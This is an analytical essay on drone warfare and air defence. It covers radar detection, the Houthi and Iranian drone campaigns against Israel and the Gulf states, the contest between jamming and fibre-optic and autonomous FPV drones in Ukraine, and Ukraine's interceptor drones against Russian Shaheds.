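All three wars are evidence that drones do best when other forces support them. They are weaker evidence of how much skill matters, because skill, money and foreign help tended to go together. Azerbaijan had better-trained forces than Armenia, but it also spent more than three times as much on defence in 2020 and had Turkish commanders and equipment. The Syrians' switch to paper is better evidence, because their results changed when they changed their behaviour.

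### What radar can detect

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, turned to radar engineering to ask whether small size, low flight and slow speed really hide a drone. Small size helps less than one might expect. The range R at which a radar can detect an object depends on the fourth root of the strength of its radar echo, σ:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving a drone's radar echo cuts the range at which radar can detect it by only about 15 per cent, and removing 99 per cent of the echo still leaves about a third of that range.

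Flying low is more effective, because the curve of the earth hides the drone. A radar on the ground can detect an aircraft flying at 10 kilometres from more than 400 kilometres away, but an aircraft at 200 metres from only 80 kilometres away. The Reaper, a large American drone that cruises at about 300 kilometres an hour, would cover that distance in 16 minutes. However, radars on hilltops, balloons or aircraft can recover much of the lost warning time, and flying low brings the drone within reach of guns. Flying slowly used to help because radars filtered out slow objects, most of which were birds or cars. Modern computers can track hundreds of objects at once, so defenders no longer need to filter out the slow ones.

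Calcara and colleagues studied only armed drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms. They left out the smallest drones because short range and light payloads limit those drones to tactical effects at most. This weight limit also excludes Iran's Shahed-136, the best-known one-way attack drone, which weighs only about 200 kilograms but can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, too far to be dismissed as tactical.

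Several of the study's arguments don't apply to a one-way attack drone on a stored route, which carries no missiles, needn't transmit anything and isn't expected back. A large drone is easier to detect because of the missiles and camera under its body and the video it sends to its pilot, and it usually has to come within about 10 kilometres of a target to fire. It can also be extremely expensive. The American surveillance drone that Iran shot down in 2019 cost more than $170 million.

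The arguments about low flight, airborne radar and guns do apply to smaller drones. So does the formula, which implies that they are harder to detect but far from invisible. A surveillance radar can track a bird-sized object from 30 to 50 kilometres away, though that leaves the defender much less time to respond.

Calcara and colleagues are more cautious about attacks in large numbers. A single gun system can carry hundreds of rounds and a dozen cheap missiles, and defenders can buy weapons in bulk too. Even so, the researchers accept that mass "might very well yield an offensive advantage", but they object to assuming that it will without considering how defences are improving.

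### The Red Sea and Israel

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in and around the Red Sea in November 2023. The US Navy says its warships there fired about 220 air defence missiles and 160 main-gun shells over the next 15 months. The Houthis never hit an American warship. In 2024 they sank two merchant ships, one with a ballistic missile and the other with an explosive boat. They also killed four sailors that year, none of them with a flying drone.

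The Navy did very well against drones, but it probably spent around half a billion dollars on missiles, most of which cost $2 million or more each. A Houthi drone cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. The Navy also failed to keep the route open for normal trade. Shipping companies cared less about its interception rate than about the chance of losing their own ship, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half in 2024. A poor armed group had imposed huge costs on much richer opponents, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that drones favour the strong. But the Houthis' missiles and boats did the worst damage, so drones were only partly responsible.

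Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 was much closer to what Calcara and colleagues would have predicted. Israel's military counted about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. It said that no drone or cruise missile entered Israeli territory, but that a few ballistic missiles got through and lightly damaged an air base. American forces alone reported destroying more than 80 of the drones, and Britain, France and Jordan also helped. American officials later said that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed on their own rather than being intercepted. A former financial adviser to the Israeli army put the cost of that night's defence at more than $1 billion. Most of that probably went on stopping the ballistic missiles, since aircraft shot down many of the drones.

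The 12-day war of June 2025 produced a similar contrast. Iran launched about 1,000 drones and 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. By Israel's account, it stopped all but one or two of the drones that reached Israel but only 80 to 90 per cent of the missiles, and those that got through killed around 30 people. American crews helped by firing more than 100 interceptors from THAAD, a system that hits ballistic missiles at very high altitude. According to press estimates, that was about a quarter of the American stock.

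### Iran against the Gulf states

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing at Gulf states that host American forces. Fainberg and Fadlon, in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, report that about half of these strikes targeted the UAE and that more than 80 per cent of the weapons it faced were drones. Before a ceasefire on 8 April, the UAE said it had intercepted 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles.

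The UAE's defence ministry published running totals during the first days. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) gives the figures for the opening day. On the second day, 21 drones struck civilian targets, according to TradeArabia's *UAE intercepts 165 ballistic missiles 541 drones Bahrain 61 missiles 34 drones* (2026). A ministry statement that Star Vision News republished about a week later reported four dead and 112 injured. The table adds the 4 March totals from Al Arabiya English's *Iran's drone and missile attacks on Gulf countries in numbers* (2026).

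| Total up to | Drones detected | Drones not intercepted | Ballistic missiles detected | Ballistic missiles that landed in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 209 | 14 | 137 | 0 |
| 1 March | 541 | 35 | 165 | 0 |
| 4 March | 941 | 65 | 189 | 1 |
| About 8 March | 1,422 | 80 | 238 | 2 |

By about 8 March, nearly 6 per cent of the drones had got past the defences, while less than 1 per cent of the ballistic missiles had landed in the country. Another 15 missiles fell into the sea. Fainberg and Fadlon say interception rates stayed above 95 per cent for both types, but the rate for drones was 93 per cent up to 4 March, according to the ministry's figures. It rose to 97 per cent over the next few days, when fewer drones were arriving each day. The defenders may have been learning, or the smaller numbers may have been easier to stop.

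Qatar's early figures show a wider gap. By 4 March, Qatar had intercepted 98 of 101 ballistic missiles but only 24 of 39 drones. The numbers are small, and some of the other 15 drones may have done no harm, but Qatar was clearly better prepared for missiles than for drones.

Interceptions could also cause damage. Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads* (2026) reports that debris from intercepted missiles started fires at Jebel Ali port, and that a drone hit a luxury hotel in Dubai. Fainberg and Fadlon nevertheless judge that the defences protected the economy, because essential services and finance continued with little disruption.

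Attacks continued after the April ceasefire. By June, Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones, according to *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (Gulf Times, 2026). *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (Alashray, 2026) reported more interceptions on 18 November, by which time the Houthis had joined the attacks. *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (Harding, 2026) cites an intelligence assessment that Saudi Arabia stopped 252 of 278 Houthi attacks in five months, a total that doesn't separate drones from missiles.

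### Warning, allies and stocks

Distance probably explains much of the difference between Israel's record against drones and the UAE's. A Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres an hour, so it needs at least five hours to cover the roughly 1,000 kilometres from Iran to Israel, and fighters can hunt it for most of the way. Dubai is less than 200 kilometres from the Iranian coast, so its defenders have about an hour.

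The UAE had success against ballistic missiles despite having only minutes of warning. It had spent years buying defences against them, including THAAD and Patriot, and it faced fewer missiles a day than Israel did after the opening salvo. Shorter-range missiles also tend to arrive more slowly, which makes them easier to hit.

The size of the defended area matters too. Saudi Arabia is about 25 times as large as the UAE, with oil facilities and airports spread across it. The Houthis launched fewer than two attacks a day in the period Harding describes, so they were hardly overwhelming the defence with numbers, but about five a month still got through. When drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, the country's ground radars were reportedly all facing in one direction. Calcara and colleagues treat that attack as a failure to cover the gaps in the defence, but a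 country that large will always have some gaps.

Nearly all these defenders had help from abroad. Australia sent the UAE an airborne radar aircraft in March 2026, and Janes (2026) reports that Britain sent an air defence system to Kuwait. Ukraine sent 201 military advisers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Calcara and colleagues recommended this kind of support in 2022, arguing that an outside power could rescue an ally from a drone campaign by sending air defences, jammers and skilled crews. The Gulf states already had plenty of expensive equipment, so the request for advisers suggests they lacked experience with cheap drones.

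Interceptor stocks were a more serious problem than one would judge from the interception rates. The UAE ordered 452 Patriot interceptors in 2019 to prepare for repeated attacks. In less than six weeks of 2026, it intercepted 537 ballistic missiles. Firing one Patriot at each would have used more than the entire order, although the UAE had other interceptors and didn't need Patriot to stop every missile. Drones could add to the shortage whenever crews had to fire an interceptor at them. Fainberg and Fadlon think Iran was trying more to use up the defenders' interceptors than to break through, and warn that the UAE came to depend on constant resupply.

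In March the United States approved an emergency arms package for the UAE worth $8.46 billion. If Iran's drones cost about as much as Russia's, $20,000 to $30,000 each, the 2,256 that the UAE shot down cost no more than $68 million in total. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the package also covers defence against ballistic missiles and some of it will last beyond this war. But even a much smaller gap would favour Iran in a long contest. The UAE also used cheaper methods against some drones, such as hunting them with attack helicopters.

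Attacking launch sites reduces the number of weapons the defender has to stop, but how well this has worked is unclear. In June 2025 Israel said it had put about half of Iran's missile launchers out of action, and daily launches fell sharply. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones Launched* (2026) credits American and Israeli strikes with a similar fall in attacks on the UAE by 14 March. Binnie, however, found no apparent reduction in ballistic missile launches after the war's third day.

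The ministry's figures largely reconcile the two. The number of ballistic missiles fell from 137 on the first day to about ten a day by the third, then stayed near that level for the rest of March. The number of drones fell more gradually, from about 270 a day over the first two days to about 120 a day in the following week and around 25 a day for the rest of the month. Strikes on Iran may have caused both declines, but Iran could also have fired heavily at the start and then saved its weapons for a longer war. If the strikes were meant to stop the attacks altogether, they failed, since Iran was still firing in November.

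### Cheap drones and the theory

Critics object that the hider-finder theory is based on large drones and on wars fought before small ones were mass-produced. Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco, for example, expect swarms of small, cheap weapons flying below about 10,000 feet to decide future battles between capable armies. An army that can accept losing most of its drones doesn't need to hide them well, and it can keep attacking after the defender has run out of suitable interceptors.

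In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues answered part of this objection before Iran's large attacks on Israel and the Gulf. They conceded some truth in the argument about expendable drones, but pointed out that the equipment a drone needs to survive in defended airspace makes it more expensive, and therefore less expendable, and that defenders have cheap weapons too. They thought swarms might one day overwhelm air defences, but only if the swarms improved faster than the defences did.

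Iran's attacks support the paper's claim that modern air defences can stop drones, even cheap ones sent in large numbers. Defences stopped more than nine in ten drones in the UAE and nearly all of them in Israel. The attacks give much less support to the paper's claim that weaker sides don't turn to drones to make up for their weakness. The evidence available in 2022 included Armenia and the Syrian government, which had used ballistic missiles or crude bombs when they were in trouble. But in 2026 Iran, badly outmatched in the air by the United States and Israel, sent about four drones at the UAE for every ballistic missile.

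Attackers can also use cheap drones against radars. The Irish Times' *Bahrain intercepts Iranian aerial attacks as Tehran says it attacked US base* (2026) reports Iran's claim that it sent six drones at an American air defence radar in November. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack. Losing six drones would cost Iran perhaps $180,000, so it could afford many failed attacks for each radar it destroyed. Destroying even one radar would leave the defender with less warning of later attacks.

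## Jamming and attack drones at the front in Ukraine

The smallest drones now cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine. Calcara and colleagues left them out of their study because they expected them to have only tactical effects. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a report for the French research institute Ifri, that drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 per cent in 2022 to between 70 and 80 per cent in 2025. They rely on an interview with a Ukrainian drone officer, but the Kyiv Independent gives a similar figure, around 80 per cent, for 2026.

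The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from its camera. It normally needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. Much of the contest at the front has been about breaking those links or doing without them.

### From radio to cable and camera

In spring 2022 Ukrainian soldiers used commercial Chinese drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away, and Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers. A jammer works when its interference is stronger at the receiver than the wanted signal. The Ukrainians therefore added amplifiers and moved their antennas away from the pilot. They also added a second battery, and by autumn the drones had a range of 10.5 kilometres.

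FPV drones arrived in early 2023 and could attack any vehicle or trench directly, so a few large jammers were no longer enough. During that year jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. Both armies also listened for the frequencies enemy drones were using and jammed those. Pilots then changed frequency. This often worked until the other side adjusted its jammers, because a small jammer doesn't have the power to drown out every frequency at once.

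Jamming also disrupts the army that uses it. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the London defence institute RUSI, Watling (2025) reports that Ukrainian troops have to coordinate their jammers with their own radios, sometimes platoon by platoon. If they jam heavily before an assault, they can't make good use of their own FPV drones and depend more on unguided artillery. This gives an army a second reason to want drones that don't use radio, because they are immune to its own jammers as well as the enemy's.

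The optical fibre drones that reached the front in 2024 met both needs. They also give off no radio signal to detect, and a pilot can fly one along a trench or into a building, where a radio link might fail even without jamming. But the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Russia was the first to produce fibre drones in quantity, from November 2024, while Ukraine struggled to do so. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russian fibre drones usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports mention 50 or 65.

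Terminal guidance spread over the same period. Engineers add a small computer and camera to the drone's normal controls, and software on the computer steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. The simplest software follows a patch of contrast in the image, a method soldiers call "pixel lock". More advanced software is trained to recognise types of object and is better at tracking a vehicle that passes behind a tree.

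The farther from its target a drone's software can take over, the larger the jammed area the drone can cross. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, says that the range of target recognition had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. If a vehicle's jammer cuts the link 500 metres away, a drone with the older software loses its pilot before it can recognise the vehicle, while a drone with the newer software has already locked on.

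Jamming the pilot's radio link doesn't stop a drone that is controlled through a fibre-optic cable or has a working lock on its target, so soldiers have gone back to physical protection. Kirichenko, a journalist writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes tunnels of wire and netting over Ukrainian supply roads. Watling found artillery crews keeping their guns dug in behind mesh screens, which they open only to fire. A suitably modified tank can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. Soldiers also shoot at drones with small arms and, increasingly, send up interceptor drones.

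Many of these defences are fixed in place, so an army that has covered the roads behind its own lines with nets can't take that protection along when it advances.

Russian forces also hunt the pilots. This works against fibre drones too, because their pilots also have to stay still while flying and may be spotted. The danger has pushed Ukrainian pilots back from the front, so their drones cannot reach as far beyond it. According to Ukrainian military statistics that Watling reviewed, most FPV kills in 2025 happened within three kilometres on either side of Ukraine's forward positions.

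### Measured effects

Some of the best figures on jamming are for satellite-guided weapons, which use GPS to correct their course. The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments that Ukraine's military wrote between autumn 2023 and April 2024. RUSI published later Ukrainian military figures in a December 2025 study of Russian air defences.

| Weapon | Share that hit | What changed | Who counted |
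|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | Over 50%, then under 10% | Russian jamming during 2023 | Ukrainian military, in The Washington Post |
| Excalibur, another account | 70%, then 6% | Russian jamming during 2023 | Ukrainian experts interviewed for the Kostiuk and colleagues report |
| GMLRS guided rocket | Nearly 70% in 2022, about 30% in 2023–24, often about 8% in 2025 | Mainly better Russian interception | Ukrainian military, in RUSI |
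| GBU-39 glide bomb | Nearly 90% | Little affected by jamming up to early 2024 | Ukrainian military, in The Washington Post |
| FPV drone | 10–20%, then 70–80% | Autonomous navigation added | CSIS estimate |

Both accounts describe a collapse in Excalibur's effectiveness, though neither final figure is precise. The Ukrainian assessors counted only observed hits, and they warned that crews later fired far fewer shells, many of which landed unobserved. Crews had also tired of the shell because each shot needed special calculations and programming. Ukraine stopped using it in 2023.

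Jamming made air-dropped JDAM bombs less accurate but did not make them useless. Ukraine received the bombs in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming was making some miss by between 20 metres and more than a kilometre. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May. Russia added more jammers over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, but it was above 60 per cent for much of the year.

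The fall in the GMLRS rocket's hit rate is harder to attribute, because jamming and interception both lower it. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming had made the rocket's launcher, the HIMARS, "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war. But Ukraine's military still considered the rockets effective in 2024, despite misses of 15 metres or more. RUSI attributes the fall to Russian air defence crews, who learned to track the rockets and shoot them down. It adds that hit rates recover when Ukraine combines the rockets with good intelligence, its own jamming and other weapons, although this takes time and rules out many targets.

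CSIS's estimate implies that autonomous navigation brings a large improvement in FPV drones' hit rate. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, a unit needs nearly seven drones on average for each hit, and 19 to be 95 per cent sure of at least one. At 75 per cent, it needs 1.3 drones on average, and three to be 95 per cent sure. CSIS says autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but its own figures give a ratio of 3.5 to eight. The definition of success may also be generous, since CSIS notes that the drones are not very precise and that Ukrainian forces may accept a strike within a "reasonable radius".

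Experienced pilots gave Watling a very different account. One officer in a drone regiment said his pilots "would never use pixel lock" if they could keep the video feed, because it caused a "massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. The exceptions were objects with a regular outline, such as air defence systems, antennas and other drones.

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different conditions. In an invented example, a skilled pilot hits half the time when the link holds and never when it fails, while the software hits 35 per cent of the time either way. If the enemy jams 70 per cent of flights, the pilot alone averages 15 per cent and the software alone 35 per cent. A pilot who hands over to the software only when the link fails averages 39.5 per cent. So the software can more than double a heavily jammed unit's hit rate, even though a skilled pilot does better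 without it when the link holds. CSIS attributes the low manual rate to poor piloting as well as jamming, so novices probably gain more from the software than the men Watling interviewed would.

In the same example, a fibre drone flown by the same pilot would hit 50 per cent of the time, minus any reduction caused by the drone's extra weight. That would make fibre the best choice within its range. Units' choices also suggest this. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

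### How long a cycle lasts

Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded in summer 2025 that the two sides were developing new drones and new defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. Kirichenko estimated at about the same time that the cycle typically took a few months, and occasionally a few weeks. David Axe quotes both estimates in an article for CEPA and contrasts them with the US Army's development cycle of three or four years.

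These are experts' impressions, and they cover changes of very different sizes. Kirichenko's example of a short cycle is Russian crews trying new frequencies, which needs little new equipment. Fixing the JDAM took about three months, and Russia then took about two months to reduce its hit rate again. Ukraine's National Guard did not reach its 70 per cent share until almost two years after Russia began producing fibre drones in quantity. A cycle of weeks is realistic only for adjusting drones and jammers that an army already has.

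Axe describes a case from late 2025 that lies between these extremes. Most Ukrainian drones carried daylight cameras, which can't see through thick fog, so from October Russian armoured vehicles advanced under its cover and helped break the defence of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then took only a couple of months to fit thermal cameras to a large share of its small drones. Russia's average daily gains peaked at the start of December and fell by about 85 per cent before the end of the year. Axe credits the cameras, but they can't have been the only cause, since the weather was also changing and Russia had taken heavy losses.

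Several things make this speed possible. Both sides build their drones largely from commercial motors, batteries and chips, so a designer can order a different part where a missile manufacturer would have to develop one. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* describes hundreds of Ukrainian companies that can design, build and field a new weapon within weeks, and says most of the drone models Ukraine was producing in 2025 hadn't existed a year earlier. Units can buy directly from these companies and tell them what failed. Kirichenko thinks this contact between developers and soldiers matters most. Ukraine also ranks its units by verified drone kills, so commanders soon learn when a drone has stopped being effective.

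Each army can learn from enemy drones that crash without exploding, and Kostiuk and colleagues describe both sides racing to take apart and copy each other's inventions. This shortens the cycle of adaptation and makes any lead harder to keep.

Without that contact, problems can go unfixed, as happened with the Excalibur shell. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Ukraine reported the shell's failures to Washington and got no response. The United States eventually stopped sending the shells. An American defence official disputed the complaint about slowness, saying that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes supplied fixes within hours or days.

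Some parts of the cycle can't go faster. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukraine can't shorten the time it takes to train people. Both sides also depend on Chinese components, so a change in China's export rules can delay production however quickly engineers work.

### Whether jamming caused the move to autonomy

The usual explanation for autonomous drones in this war is that jamming made them necessary. Valle (2026) makes this claim in the title *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones forward in Ukraine"). The order of events fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because many other things changed in the same years. Small jammers spread in 2023, more drones carried simple onboard guidance in 2024, and AI became the main focus of development in 2025.

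The way pilots use the software is better evidence. The pilots Watling describes avoid it for most targets as long as they have a picture from the drone. They would leave it on if they wanted it mainly because it aimed better than they did, so their behaviour suggests that its main value to skilled crews is as a backup in case they lose the link. Hills, buildings and trees can also block the signal as a drone descends, so terminal guidance would have had some use even in a war without jammers.

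Many responses to jamming don't involve autonomy. When jamming disrupted satellite-guided weapons, Ukraine asked for unguided cluster rockets, which can't be jammed and which scatter bomblets over a wide area. It also sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS. At the front, the National Guard has mainly relied on drones controlled by cable, which a human pilot steers until impact. Jamming therefore gave both armies a strong reason to stop relying on radio, but it didn't require them to hand the decision to a machine.

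A shortage of people is the most serious rival explanation. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold because the country is outnumbered. Watling noticed that drone crews could see far more targets than they could hit. Terminal guidance helps a little, since it makes the hardest part of the flight easier for a novice. But each drone still needs a pilot for the rest of the flight, so the software saves hardly any of the pilot's time. An army mainly short of pilots would want one person to control many drones. Ukraine is working on that, and the founder of one Ukrainian robotics company told Kostiuk and colleagues that a single operator could eventually control several machines. But this technology is much less developed than terminal guidance, which would be odd if the lack of pilots had been the main cause from the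 start.

Russia has moved its artillery, air defences and command posts back from the front and surrounded them with jammers. Bryan Pickens, a former American special forces soldier who has fought alongside the Ukrainians, told Kirichenko that most of the important targets are now 30 to 100 kilometres away, and that Ukraine will need more autonomous targeting to hit them. Few cables reach that far, and satellite and radio links often fail on the way.

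Even there, distance alone doesn't make autonomy necessary. In December 2025 a Russian drone unit published videos of strikes at claimed ranges of roughly 60 to more than 200 kilometres, using drones such as a fixed-wing model with a Starlink satellite terminal. A pilot can still steer where such a link survives, so the case for autonomy at this range depends on jamming as well as distance.

Cheaper computing affects when armies adopt autonomy more than why they adopt it. Compact processors can now run image recognition on a small, cheap drone, which would have been impractical a decade ago. Even so, Kostiuk and colleagues report that simpler computer vision is often preferred for the final strike because it is fast and doesn't need expensive hardware. If low cost alone explained the change, skilled pilots would presumably use the software even when they had a good video feed.

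Jamming therefore convincingly explains the use of terminal guidance, which keeps a drone on a target that a person has already chosen, but it explains less well the use of drones that choose their own targets. Those drones are useful when the link is likely to fail long before the pilot can see anything to attack, or when there aren't enough people to watch every video feed. Better jamming could still encourage their use, but so would longer-range missions or a smaller army.

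### How much autonomy is in use

Ukraine's plans for AI-guided drones far exceed their documented use at the front. In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Bondar had found Ukraine had bought about 10,000 of them, or 0.5 per cent of a year's drone purchases, though she cautioned that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million.

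The National Guard's figures suggest that the change took a different course. If 70 per cent of its drones use fibre, only 30 per cent use radio control or any other method. A fibre drone can also carry guidance software, but it needs it much less. The figures show that a large force could escape jamming mainly by using cables, but the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so they don't show that the army as a whole missed the target.

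Both sides regularly use terminal guidance in combat. According to Valle's article, pilots still flew the drones manually towards their targets in June 2026, and full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. One likely reason is that most FPV strikes happen close to Ukraine's own positions, where a drone that misidentified a vehicle could kill Ukrainian soldiers.

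Drones that coordinate with each other are at an earlier stage. Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer usually fly three to eight drones at a time. The company has trained the software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, but front-line soldiers told Kostiuk and colleagues that they remained cautious about such systems. The drones have to keep communicating with each other, which jamming can prevent, so this kind of swarming would bring back the dependence on radio that terminal guidance was meant to remove. The extra equipment also makes each drone more expensive.

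Target selection without a person is rarer still. The best-documented case is Russia's use of drones over Zaporizhzhia, a city behind the lines. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* in late October that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, and that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. The drones now in regular use mostly leave those decisions to people.

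### Who has gained

Each successful answer to jamming made drones more dangerous, which can help the army defending territory. Drones do the most harm to soldiers who have to move in the open, and an army trying to take ground has to do that more than one trying to hold it. The advancing army must also bring supplies forward along routes that the defender can watch.

The change in Russian tactics supports this. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian surveillance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the entire front, compared with 470 on the southern part alone in May 2023. Drones don't account for the whole decline, because Russia had lost many tanks by 2025 and was saving others for deliberate attacks. Russian soldiers now often approach on foot in groups of two to five, hiding from thermal cameras under special sheeting, while a command post guides them by radio. Watling describes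 a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukraine can systematically attack Russian forces, and Kirichenko puts the most dangerous zone at 15 to 20 kilometres.

Russian casualties from drones have also risen. Forces News reports a Ukrainian military count of 16,262 Russian soldiers hit by drones in July 2025 and 33,019 in December. It concludes that Russia very likely lost more soldiers to drones in December than it recruited, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the December count falls within its own estimate of Russian recruitment, 30,000 to 40,000 a month. The count is also hard to reconcile with Axe's figure of 35,000 Russians killed and wounded that month, which would leave only about 2,000 for artillery, mines and all other causes. Either Axe's total is too low, or the drone count includes some soldiers twice or some who escaped serious injury.

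Russia has nevertheless found ways to use drones in attack. The Institute for the Study of War observed in August 2025 that Russian forces had adapted short-range drones to hit Ukrainian supply routes well behind the front, and had then made notable advances in several sectors. Russian units also attack Ukrainian drone crews before sending infantry forward. Kirichenko notes that Ukraine's recorded equipment losses began to exceed Russia's in 2025, for the first time in the full-scale war. A Ukrainian officer attributed this partly to Russia concentrating on vehicles and supplies in the rear while Ukraine was hitting what it could reach at the front.

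By 2026 the attacker seemed to be doing badly again. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had "achieved literally nothing" in its spring offensive. He is not a neutral source, and minefields, artillery and Russia's own mistakes also hindered the offensive. Watling thinks Russia had the resources to attack much more effectively but wasted them by sending badly trained infantry forward with little support. Its failures are therefore weaker evidence of how much drones limit an attacker than a better army's failures would be.

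A few Ukrainian assault units have had more success by spending several days destroying Russian drone crews, jammers and supply routes around one small sector, then jamming the remaining drones while armoured vehicles bring in the infantry. Two commanders told Watling that units lost 5 to 10 per cent of their force in successful attacks of this kind, and up to 50 per cent in failed attacks without these methods. The comparison is biased in the method's favour because it sets its successes against other units' failures. But it suggests that an army can again attack on the ground without prohibitive losses when it can suppress the drones for a few hours, which supports Kallenborn's point that tactical defence can serve an offensive.

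## Long-range drones and interceptors over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities, power stations and factories far behind the front with one-way attack drones, most of them versions of the Iranian Shahed. Between December 2025 and December 2026, Ukraine learned to stop the drones, Russia brought in faster ones, and Ukraine partly caught up. Ukrainian officials announced interception rates for most of these stages, which makes this cycle easier to follow than the one at the front, though the rates come from only one side.

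Few of these drones choose their own targets, and operators can redirect some of the newer ones in flight. Human pilots also usually control the interceptor drones sent against them. The contest matters for autonomy mainly because rising speeds leave those pilots very little time to react.

### Guns, false signals and decoys

When Russia began using Shaheds in 2022, Ukraine's radars were built to find faster and larger targets and often missed small drones flying low. Soldiers with heavy machine guns, searchlights and shoulder-fired missiles drove around at night and listened for the engines. Terzi and Khomovska (2026), of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, describe how engineers built a warning system that detected the same sound. By 2025 it had more than 14,000 acoustic sensors at $400 to $1,000 each, so the network cost about as much as a few Patriot missiles.

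This worked well for a while. In the first half of 2024 Ukraine destroyed 1,953 of 2,277 Shaheds, or 86 per cent, and credited the mobile gun teams with more than 80 per cent of those kills. It also broadcast false satellite signals that sent some drones off course, occasionally into Belarus or back to Russia. By December 2024 Ukraine was shooting down or diverting 97 per cent of the drones.

Russia responded in 2025 mostly by launching more drones and missiles, about 56,600 compared with 15,700 in 2024. Many were cheap decoys of foam and plywood, which made crews waste ammunition and reveal their positions. Russia also improved its drones' antennas against jamming, and flew some of them at altitudes of 3 to 4 kilometres, well above the 2-kilometre reach of most gun teams. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 97 per cent in January to 81 per cent in December, which made a drone about six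 times as likely to get through.

### The interceptors of spring 2026

Ukrainian units had used interceptor drones regularly since the spring of 2025, so interceptors were in service throughout that decline. They took about a year to reach a scale that mattered. Terzi and Khomovska put production at around 45,000 a month by January 2026. In *A war of drones*, an analysis for the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report that interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March than in February.

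Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December to 90 per cent in March. The defence ministry credited both new systems and improvements to old ones, so the interceptors probably don't account for all of the increase.

An interceptor crew receives a warning, moves to a firing position, launches the interceptor, and steers it into the target by hand or with some automatic help. This works only if the interceptor is faster than the target. A Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres an hour, while the fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reached 300 to 400. If a Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour is 5 kilometres ahead, an interceptor flying at 300 catches it in two and a half minutes.

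Interception also depends on knowing where the target is. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) describes an air defence commander in Kyiv watching his sector on a tablet connected to a central radar system. Without that radar data, a crew would have to wait until it heard or saw the drone, and by then most of the time for intercepting it would be gone.

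By the spring, the number of interceptors was no longer the main limit. Ukraine was building more than five interceptors for every drone or decoy that Russia launched in May, its heaviest month of the spring. But Terzi and Khomovska found that units lacked trained crews and radar coverage had gaps. Crews also lost targets because of weather and jamming, and sometimes needed several interceptors to bring down one drone.

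Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of 11 to 17 May, and then its attacks declined noticeably. Harasym and colleagues take the decline as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage. This is one of the few cases where an attacker sent fewer weapons after a defence improved, as the optimistic theory of defence predicts. But the lull was short, so Russia may also have been saving resources for a new weapon.

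### The jets

Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and about 1,500 in July. Tu.no's *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina* (2026) ("Russian jet-powered drones cause big problems for Ukraine"), a Norwegian report on Ukrainian military data that Reuters obtained, gives 2,850 for August. The jet-powered drones fly at up to 500 kilometres an hour, and by September they made up more than 70 per cent of the drones in some attacks.

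An interceptor that flies at 300 kilometres an hour can't catch a jet from behind. It has to meet the jet head-on, at a closing speed of 800 kilometres an hour, and the two cover the last kilometre in four and a half seconds. A pilot can do very little in that time, so Ukraine had a strong reason to automate its interceptors. Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said that crews had managed head-on interceptions with both automatic guidance and manual control, but the technology still needed work.

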